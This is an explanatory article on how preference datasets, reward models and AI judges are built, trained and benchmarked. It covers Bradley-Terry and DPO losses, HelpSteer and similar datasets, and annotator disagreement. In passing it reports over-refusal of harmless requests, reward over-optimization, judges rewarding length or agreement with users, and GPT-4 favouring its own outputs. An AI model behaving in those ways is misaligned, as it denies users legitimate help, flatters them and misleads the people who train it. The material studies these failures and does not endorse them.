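# Preference datasets and reward-model benchmarks: how judges of AI output are trained, tested and scored

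## Preference pairs, reward models and judges

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another AI model. Developers use the scores to train chatbots and image generators, and to pick the best of several answers to the same question. Most reward models learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses: the one an annotator marked as better (the chosen response) and the other (the rejected response). A general-purpose language model can do the same job without special training, by reading two responses and stating which is better. Both are called judges, a term for any model that scores or ranks responses. A judge's mistakes affect the models trained with it and the outputs it selects, so researchers test judges on benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks are collections of preference pairs for which the better response is already known.

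### Why developers train on comparisons

Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a considerate reply. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. People can recognise when the job is done well, but a reward based on the robot's sensor readings is hard to get right, and a simplified one can lead to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want.

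So the researchers asked people which of two clips of a simulated robot was better. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds per answer. For one task the researchers made the comparisons themselves. They gave 900 answers in under an hour and used them to train a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward formula.

Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. Scores out of ten would carry more information per answer if people gave them consistently. To test whether comparisons are also better to learn from, they fitted one version of the reward model to the true scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither method won consistently on Atari games. The case for comparisons therefore rests mostly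 on what people find easy, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, claims only that comparisons are "often" easier and more reliable than scores.

### One pair, from prompt to training step

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a nervous twenty-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date. The next day he will cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. A model trained only to imitate human-written summaries wrote about going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago. Another model's summary included the first date, the cycling and his nerves.

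A labeler reads the post and both summaries and picks one. The researchers' standard was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who cannot read it. If the labeler picks the summary that mentions cycling, the training step uses the post, both summaries and that choice, but not the labeler's reasons.

Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons. Labelers agreed with the researchers on about 77% of a sample, and the researchers agreed with each other on about 73%. So another careful reader would have reversed roughly one label in four.

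The reward model starts as a copy of the summarising language model. The developers add an output layer that turns the network's internal state into a single number. The model takes the post and the chosen summary as input and outputs a score, then does the same for the post and the rejected summary. Training adjusts the weights to raise the chosen summary's score relative to the rejected one's.

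### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

How far the weights move depends on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength, and the probability that it wins is its share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is written as e raised to a score, the probability depends only on the gap d, the chosen score minus the rejected score:

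P(chosen wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

loss = −log P = log(1 + e^(−d))

Suppose the reward model scores the cycling summary 2.4 and its rival 1.4. The gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% predicted probability that the labeler prefers the cycling summary. If the labeler picked that summary, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler picked the rival, the gap between the chosen and rejected summaries is −1, the predicted probability of that choice is only 27%, and the loss is 1.31.

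| Score gap | Predicted preference | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap equals one minus the predicted probability of the observed label. At a gap of 1, that is 0.27 when the label agrees with the model and 0.73 when it disagrees. Unexpected labels therefore change the model most, and some of them are mistakes. To limit the effect of mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95% however large the gap grows.

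The loss depends only on differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every response to the Reddit post changes no prediction. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, that two reward functions produce identical preference probabilities if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a proof is therefore no evidence that the poem is better. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their finished scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, which sets the overall level but does not make scores comparable across prompts.

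*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several weaknesses of the model. The model doesn't allow for ties, but this is easy to fix. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good and counted that as half a vote for each, which pulls the gap between their scores towards zero. The model also rules out circular preferences. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, even if people prefer C to A. The most consequential weakness is that the model combines every quality into one number. A response can be safe but unhelpful, or helpful but unsafe, and how the score weighs safety against helpfulness depends on whatever trade-off the labels happened to imply.

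### Scalar reward models, generative judges and implicit rewards

A scalar reward model, like the one for Reddit summaries, outputs one number for a prompt and a response. *Omni-Reward* (2025) also uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train a judge of text, images, video and audio. It updates only the language part and the scoring layer, and keeps the image and audio encoders fixed.

A generative judge states its verdict in text. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model receives instructions and two responses, writes an explanation, and ends with the letter A or B. Developers who need a numerical score take the logarithm of the probability the model gave each letter. If A had 80% and B had 20%, the scores are −0.22 and −1.61. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between them, 1.39, back into 80%.

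Some generative judges are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt. Others are trained specifically to judge, increasingly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of outputs that received high rewards. *Omni-Reward* trained a judge this way on 10,000 samples. The reward depended only on whether the judge's stated preference matched the label, not on the quality of its explanation.

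The two kinds also differ in how much computation they need. A scalar reward model scores each response on its own, which the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) calls pointwise scoring. Many generative judges compare two responses at a time, and comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 comparisons. To avoid this, *IRPM* (2026) trains a generative judge to score responses singly, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines scalar and generative judging in one system.

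Rafailov and colleagues showed that a language model can also serve as its own reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate judge and trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. The derivation starts from the usual goal of preference training: maximise reward, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the starting model. The best possible model under that goal multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solved for the reward, this gives

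reward = β × log(p / p₀) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where p is the trained model's probability for the response and p₀ the starting model's. The last term is practically impossible to compute, but Bradley-Terry uses only differences within a prompt, so it cancels. What remains, β × log(p / p₀), is the implicit reward. With β at 0.1, suppose training made the chosen response 148 times more probable and the rejected response 148 times less. The implicit rewards are then +0.5 and −0.5, the gap is 1, and the predicted preference is 73% again. A factor of 148 sounds drastic, but over a response of a hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) it comes to about 5% per token.

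### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score highly. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarize text, they subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model, partly to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. If the penalty is too weak, scores keep rising while the responses get worse, which is called over-optimization. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

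Best-of-N does not change the language model. The model writes N responses to a prompt, the judge scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for judges of text, tested this with 16 responses per prompt. Best-of-N only needs the judge to rank responses to the same prompt, which is what Bradley-Terry training teaches. Using a single cut-off score to filter a dataset of mixed prompts is riskier because it compares scores across prompts.

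Researchers applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and to text summaries in 2020. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated September 2026), Lambert writes that RLHF dominated interest in post-training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant) in early 2023. He now treats it as one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Preference training is still the main method for qualities that a program can't check, such as tone and style.

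### Four things to judge

Preference pairs can encode almost any standard, but four matter most for judges of text and images. In the table, the triangle and tattoo pairs are condensed from examples by Malik and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

| Quality | Meaning | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | The response does what the user asked, and does it correctly | What kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°? | An acute scalene triangle. | An obtuse triangle, because 80° is more than 90°. |
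| Visual faithfulness | A description states only what the image shows, or a generated image shows what the prompt asked for | Describe this photo. (It shows two dogs on a sofa.) | Two dogs are lying on a sofa. | Two dogs and a cat are lying on a sofa. |
| Safety | The response declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones | Give me a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. | A refusal that mentions the risk of infection. | A list of parts and building steps. |
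| Judgment quality | The judge reaches its verdict for sound reasons | Which answer about the triangle is better? | The first, because all three angles are below 90°. | The first, because it sounds more confident. |

Helpfulness is the broadest of these. *RewardBench 2* splits much of it into domains for factual accuracy, mathematics, following precise instructions and staying on topic.

Some people would prefer the rejected answer about the tattoo gun, and such disagreement is common in safety labels. A test made only of pairs like this one would also give full marks to a judge that favours every refusal. Safety data therefore also needs pairs in which the refusal is the wrong answer, such as one where a chatbot declines to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. Refusing a harmless request like this is called over-refusal.

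For judgment quality, the two "responses" are themselves verdicts. In the example both name the right winner, so only the reasons make one better than the other. A judge that favors the more confident response, or the one that comes first in its prompt (position bias), will be right whenever the better response happens to have that feature.

### Pairwise accuracy

The standard measure of a judge is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which it prefers the chosen response. A scalar reward model is correct on a pair when it scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. Guessing gives 50%. In most of their benchmark, Malik and colleagues set one chosen response against three rejected ones. The judge has to rank the chosen response first, so guessing gives 25%.

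Accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap, not its size. If one judge has gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −3 on four pairs, and another has gaps of 3, 3, 3 and −0.1, both score 75%. Their average Bradley-Terry losses are 1.25 and 0.22. The first judge's loss is higher because it is barely right on three pairs and badly wrong on the fourth.

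## How preference data for text is collected

A reward model learns to reproduce its training labels, and pairwise accuracy is calculated as if the labels in a test set were correct. Both therefore depend on how the labels were collected: where the prompts came from, which models answered them, who the annotators were, what they had to decide, and which labels the researchers discarded. Commercial developers reveal little about this. As Wang, Dong and colleagues noted in *HelpSteer2* (2024), Meta disclosed only that it had used more than a million comparisons for its Llama 2 models. Most public knowledge comes from open datasets, such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer series.

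### Prompts

NVIDIA's researchers took more than 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. They sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly across topics, and gave the most complex prompts double weight. They removed non-English prompts and tried to remove those containing code, because their annotators were not expected to read other languages or to program. The dataset therefore has almost no examples for training a judge to compare programs.

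Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filled some of these gaps with *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Of their 40,476 pairs, 8,857 involve code in 14 programming languages, 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English, and 4,918 concern science and mathematics. They filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so a judge trained on the data learns little about when a refusal is right.

Gaps in the prompts can carry over to models trained with the resulting judge. The NVIDIA team used one of its reward models to train a chatbot, which beat GPT-4o on creative writing and coding in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. The chatbot trailed GPT-4o on data analysis, 52.5 to 57.3, and the team suspects that its dataset contains too few data analysis tasks.

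### Responses

The models that write the responses determine which differences a judge can learn. A single NVIDIA model wrote all the responses in the original HelpSteer dataset of 2023. For HelpSteer2, the researchers used several generations of NVIDIA models, from 8 to 340 billion parameters, along with Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. People wrote 6% of the responses.

The newer responses were almost all coherent, with an average coherence rating of 3.64 out of 4. Coherence therefore became a weaker predictor of how helpful annotators found a response, and its correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. A judge trained on responses from weak models may learn to reward coherence, which nearly every modern response has, and learn less about how to detect factual errors.

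In both HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3-Preference, the two responses to a prompt always come from different sources. This makes them more likely to differ in some interesting way, but if one model usually wins, a judge can learn to recognise that model's writing as a shortcut. Test data carries the same risk. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions, strong closed models wrote a larger share of the chosen responses, and mid-sized models appeared more often among the rejected ones. A judge with no legal knowledge could get some of these pairs right by telling the two groups of models apart.

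### What the annotator has to decide

The simplest question to ask annotators is which response is better. Anthropic used it for HH-RLHF, its 2022 dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In the helpfulness part, crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. Bai, Jones and colleagues report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that they told workers "lying isn't helpful". The researchers think this instruction explains why their models became somewhat more honest, even though no label measured honesty separately.

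For HelpSteer2, annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, instead of picking a winner. If longer answers win more often, a judge trained only on winners and losers may learn to reward length. Training the judge to predict verbosity as well can help it distinguish a good answer from a long one.

However, two answers can both deserve a rating of 3 even though one is slightly better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added a second set of labels for the same responses, comparing them on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the combined labels still showed a preference for one response 45.5% of the time.

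With both kinds of label for the same responses, the team could compare the training methods fairly. They scored the resulting judges on RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models. A model trained to predict the helpfulness rating scored 93.0%, and one trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5%. The Bradley-Terry model ignored the strength of each preference, so the researchers tried two ways of including it. With m as the strength, from 1 to 3, and d as the score gap:

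margin loss = log(1 + e^(−(d − m)))

scaled loss = m × log(1 + e^(−d))

The margin loss pushes the model toward a larger score gap when the annotator's preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. For such a pair with a score gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The margin loss did not improve on 91.5%, but the scaled loss reached 92.7%. Training first on ratings and then on preferences with the scaled loss reached 93.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from recording how much better the chosen response was, which either ratings or preferences can do.

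Some datasets collect several responses per prompt. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes two, PRISM and Community Alignment, in which the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. PRISM users score every response from 1 to 100, which gives a comparison and a margin for every pair. Community Alignment users only pick the best of four, so the order of the other three is unknown.

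Asking about one quality at a time can also make annotators more consistent. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues (2023) collected separate labels for helpfulness and safety, as well as a single overall preference. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on the overall preference. To give an overall preference, each annotator has to weigh safety against helpfulness, and people do this differently.

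The written guidelines matter as much as the answer format. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA told annotators of code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those pairs scored 54.8%, hardly better than guessing, on the coding part of JudgeBench, where only the correctness of the program counts. The researchers suggest keeping these labels and adding data about correctness, since readable code matters to working programmers.

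### Paid annotators

HH-RLHF contains 161,000 training comparisons and 8,550 test comparisons, according to *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026). Bai and colleagues selected its crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the AI, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. They did not filter workers by how often they agreed with others, and when they later measured agreement, it averaged about 63%, which they called poor.

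OpenAI screened its annotators more directly for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors after testing how well they identified harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while members of a separate group, whose labels the researchers did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time.

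About 1,000 annotators in the United States, working through the contractor Scale AI, rated responses for HelpSteer2. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed widely. The dataset has only 10,681 pairs, yet a Llama 3 70B model trained on it scored 88.8% on RewardBench, compared with 73.9% for the same model trained on the much larger HH-RLHF. Cleaner labels are a plausible reason, but HelpSteer2 also has newer responses and detailed ratings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of label quality.

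More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3-Preference. Those judging science needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed work experience in software engineering. They could search the internet but not use language models.

The choice of contractor may have affected the labels. Scale AI's annotators most often called one response clearly "better". Annotators from Translated, which handled the multilingual pairs, gave more hedged answers, and their average preference was often close to zero. The firms may train annotators differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the responses differed less in quality. Whatever the reason, the scaled loss gives annotators who favour strong verdicts more influence over the judge.

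Human labelling continues in 2026, often for narrower purposes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 821 usable judgments from 87 people about how a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user. Participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale that included "about the same". Ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the variation in preference data therefore comes from people changing their minds. The researchers tested models only on the "much better" pairs, which makes the test more reliable but removes the close calls.

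### AI labels

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers have used language models instead. GPT-4 labeled the responses in UltraFeedback and Nectar, both released in late 2023. The NVIDIA team considers GPT-4's labels better than the human labels in early datasets such as HH-RLHF, but lists several drawbacks. GPT-4 scored only 86.0% on RewardBench, below the best reward models trained on careful human labels. It also tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it, and a judge trained on its labels can learn the same preference. OpenAI's terms of use also restrict some commercial uses of the data.

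The evidence on quality is mixed. Wu's survey cites work in which training with AI feedback matched training with human feedback. But HelpSteer2-Preference reports that a small Llama 2 model trained on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF scored below 55% on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, little better than guessing.

### User votes

Collecting votes from users avoids paying labelers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users ask their own questions, see two responses, usually from different models, and vote for one. They know what they wanted, but they judge by their own standards and may not check facts. Researchers have turned 16,000 of these votes into a benchmark for reward models.

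People may vote for responses that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested this by checking which response in each pair did more to validate the user's view. Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF labels often favoured the more validating response, while Community Alignment labels often favoured the less validating one. But in the first two datasets, the preferred responses were only slightly more likely to agree with the user inappropriately. Many users are right, and a response that confirms a correct claim should win. A judge could still learn from these labels to reward agreement whether or not the user is right.

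Researchers can also infer preferences from votes that people cast for other reasons. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 comparisons of comments from 18 Reddit forums. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than one posted earlier. The timing matters because older comments have had longer to collect votes. People wrote all the comments, so a judge trained on these pairs learns what Reddit users like in each other's comments, which may differ from what they want from a chatbot.

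### Joint human and AI curation

The largest of these datasets combines human and AI labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and called the collection SynPref-40M. Language models wrote the prompts or responses in over 99% of the pairs. The researchers had to work out which existing labels to trust.

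In the first stage, people and language models worked through fewer than a million pairs:

1. Language models described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good response would need.
2. Human annotators used these notes to check a small set of pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run to see whether it worked. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves.
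3. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the human-checked pairs.
4. They searched for new pairs resembling those on which the reward model was wrong or unsure. A wrong answer triggered a search for eight similar pairs. A correct answer with 60% confidence triggered a search for four, and one with 90% confidence a search for only one.
5. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. The process then began again, for eight rounds in total.

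In the second stage, the researchers processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. They kept a pair without further labelling if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label, and had language models label most of the others. They also used a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, to test whether labels were consistent with human judgment. They kept 26 million pairs in total. An eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model in the comparison.

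In an early version of the project, the researchers added 12 million unfiltered pairs and saw no improvement over the initial model. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3.

This had more to do with the information and tools the annotators had than with their being human. In a further experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, which is within the 0.6-point variation between the sets of pairs they labelled. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had the notes on each pair, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other tools. The language models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones might do better on their own.

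Liu and colleagues then relabelled the human-checked pairs in different ways and compared the results with the original labels:

| Who relabelled the pairs | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-checked examples | 93% | 84% |

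The combined methods have an advantage here, because people with access to language models produced the original labels. The table is better evidence that the process is consistent than that it is right. The researchers also acknowledge that asking everyone to follow the same notes may leave out minority preferences.

### Filtering by agreement

Most projects use agreement between annotators to decide which labels to keep. NVIDIA measures agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa:

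kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The weighting squares the distance between two ratings, so a difference of four points counts 16 times as much as a difference of one.

| Dataset | Kappa at first | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness ratings) | 0.465 | 0.791 |
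| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Not reported | 0.890 |

Part of the improvement for HelpSteer2 came from clearer guidelines and from removing unreliable annotators. The researchers and their contractor excluded about half of all annotations. For HelpSteer2-Preference, most of the improvement came from selecting labels that agreed. The researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. This removed 10% of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. They then dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average label rounded to zero.

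This procedure can hide disagreement. Suppose five annotators give a pair the scores −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The procedure keeps the three most similar scores (1, 2 and 2) and labels Response 2 as better, even though two of the five annotators preferred Response 1. A kappa of 0.89 after such filtering therefore measures agreement among the labels that were kept, not how closely people who read the same two responses would usually agree.

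### Why annotators disagree

Filtering out disagreements would do little harm if most of them were mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels in HelpSteer2, including pairs that NVIDIA had dropped, and in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair and 10,461 pairs according to *ResponseRank* (2025). The paper called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

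They read 100 of these pairs from each dataset to work out the causes. One pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | What the prompt was asking for | 20% | 22% |
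| Taste | Which piece of creative writing was nicer | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knew | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | Whether a mistake was there, or mattered | 14% | 24% |
| Type of refusal | Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |

Fewer disputes were about whether the model should refuse at all or what it was capable of. Another 16% in MultiPref involved safety. Three of the researchers independently classified another 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa just under 0.6), so the percentages are rough.

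Still, differences in taste or interpretation influenced over three-quarters of the disagreements. One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In the first response, the model introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the second it displayed a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Another prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Better annotator training would not settle either case.

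### What dropping and voting lose

Dropping contested pairs has a practical justification. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that a reward model trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on irrelevant features such as text formatting, though they did not publish figures. But a judge trained without contested pairs gets no examples of prompts on which reasonable people differ, so nothing in its training teaches it to give similar scores to competing responses to those prompts.

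Majority voting keeps the pair but discards the minority's labels. Suppose three of four annotators prefer response A. If training uses all four labels, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model predicts a 75% preference for A, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1. If training uses only the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, which pushes the model to be more certain than the annotators were.

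Zhang and colleagues found that training reward models on every annotator's label, rather than only the majority label, wasn't enough to make them distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. The models became less confident overall. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, average confidence in the preferred response fell from 79% to 67%, but the models remained about as confident on contested pairs. The researchers also tested whether a small score gap could identify the most divisive pairs, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. The model trained on majority labels scored 0.46 and the one trained on all labels scored 0.44.

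A reward model that predicts two numbers for each response, an average score and how much annotators' scores will vary, was more successful. Training compares the predicted spread of opinion with the actual mixture of ties, slight preferences and strong preferences. This model scored 0.62 at identifying divisive pairs and predicted preferences as accurately as the ordinary model trained on majority labels (66.4% compared with 66.3%). The individual labels therefore contained information about disagreement that a single score per response could not represent. A dataset that publishes only the majority's choice makes this kind of training impossible.

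### How label errors limit a judge's measured score

Some labels really are wrong, and in a test set they lower the score of a good judge. Suppose a judge picks the better response 95% of the time, the labels are right 90% of the time, and the two make errors independently. On a pairwise test they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The judge's measured accuracy is 86%, nine points below its true accuracy. Out of 1,000 pairs, it disagrees with the label on 140. The judge is right in 95 of those, so about two-thirds of its apparent mistakes are labeling errors.

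Label errors also shrink the differences between judges:

| Labels that are right | Score of a perfect judge | Score of a 95% judge | Score of an 85% judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 78% |
| 84% | 84% | 81% | 74% |
| 70% | 70% | 68% | 64% |

The last two judges are ten points apart when all labels are correct, but four points apart when only 70% are. On a small benchmark, chance could easily reverse their order.

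Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of how many labels are right, which nobody can observe directly. If two people are each right with probability p and make independent errors, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's contractors corresponds to a p of about 84%. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three such people would be right about 93% of the time, which is the best argument for paying several annotators per pair. But the calculation assumes that every pair has a right answer. The necklace question may not have one, in which case a vote only records which taste is more common.

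Independence is a strong assumption too. A judge trained on labels from the same annotators or language model is likely to share some of their errors. In the original example, the judge's score could be anywhere from 85%, if it and the labels are never wrong on the same pair, to 95%, if the labels are also wrong wherever the judge is. A perfect judge would score 90% on this test, so any judge that scores higher must be reproducing some of the labels' mistakes.

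## How preference data for visual faithfulness is collected

A chatbot's answer to a question about a photo can be fluent and detailed but wrong about what the photo shows. Researchers call the invented details hallucinations. To penalise them, a judge has to compare the answer with the image. It learns to do this from preference data only if it can't tell which answer is better from the text alone.

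Suppose a photo shows a bowl of oranges and a blue mug on a kitchen table, and the prompt asks what is on the table. The chosen answer is "A bowl of oranges and a blue mug" and the rejected one is "A bowl of oranges and a silver spoon". Both are plausible and about equally long, so anyone who hasn't seen the photo can only guess which was chosen. If the photo showed a silver spoon instead of the mug, the label would be reversed.

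Suppose the rejected answer is "A bowl of oranges and a blue mug, with a cat watching from a chair", but the photo has no cat. If most rejected answers in a dataset have an invented detail added at the end, a judge can score well by penalising extra details and ignoring the image. It will then also penalise answers that mention a cat when the photo contains one.

### Comparing whole answers

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues extended RLHF from text to vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. Their model and dataset are known as LLaVA-RLHF. The researchers sampled pairs of answers from one model and asked crowdworkers which answer had fewer hallucinations, or which was more helpful if the two tied. They collected 10,000 comparisons for $3,000.

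Their reward model started as a copy of the model it was meant to judge, so it was likely to misread the same images. In early experiments it sometimes missed hallucinations. The researchers therefore gave it written facts about each image, both in training and in use. For most questions, these were five captions from an existing image dataset. If none of the captions for the kitchen photo mentions a spoon, that is evidence against a spoon, though only weak evidence because captions leave things out. The reward model can use this evidence even when it can't make out the object in the image.

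To measure the effect, the team wrote MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions on which an earlier model had hallucinated. GPT-4 rated the answers without seeing the images, using a human-written reference answer and a list of the objects in each image.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | MMHal-Bench (faithfulness) | LLaVA-Bench (general helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1.8 | 86.3 |
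| RLHF with an ordinary reward model | 1.8 | 93.4 |
| RLHF with extra facts | 2.1 | 94.1 |

The ordinary reward model made the answers more helpful but not more faithful. The researchers think the model learned to earn higher rewards by writing longer answers. The version with extra facts also lost points for wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions, so the facts may not explain the whole improvement.

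### Correcting the wrong words

Comparing whole answers is difficult when both contain mistakes, such as when one description gives the wrong time on a clock and the other invents a chair. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rewrite the wrong parts of an answer instead. They used the corrected version as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. For example, an annotator would change "silver spoon" to "blue mug" and leave the rest alone.

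The dataset has only 1,400 answers, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. Wrong objects make up 41% of the corrections, wrong positions 20% and wrong numbers 17%. Most of the others concern actions or attributes such as colour.

The researchers trained on these pairs with a variant of DPO that gives each corrected token five times the weight of an unchanged one:

score = (sum of log p over unchanged tokens + 5 × sum of log p over corrected tokens) / (number of unchanged tokens + 5 × number of corrected tokens)

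In an answer with 60 unchanged tokens and 4 corrected ones, the corrections get 20/80 of the weight, or 25%. Without the extra weight they would get 6%.

People then checked the trained model's answers to the 146 questions in the MHumanEval test. The share containing at least one hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The paper's headline figure, a 34.8% reduction, covers only hallucinated objects, which appeared in 33.6% of answers before training and 21.9% after.

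Part of the overall improvement came from separately training the model on human-written answers to short questions about images, which alone reduced the overall rate to 65.1%. This training did not reduce object hallucinations, so the corrections account for all of the improvement in object hallucinations. The extra weight on corrected tokens mattered less, since ordinary DPO on the same data reached 57.5%, a difference of about three answers out of 146.

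Training on 200 corrections reduced hallucinations about as much as training on roughly ten times as many comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF.

The team used human checkers partly because they found GPT-4 unreliable at detecting hallucinations on MMHal-Bench, where the written notes on the images are incomplete. Sun and colleagues had reported 94% agreement between GPT-4 and people, but for only two models' answers. MMHal-Bench scores are therefore weaker evidence than human checks.

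### AI ratings

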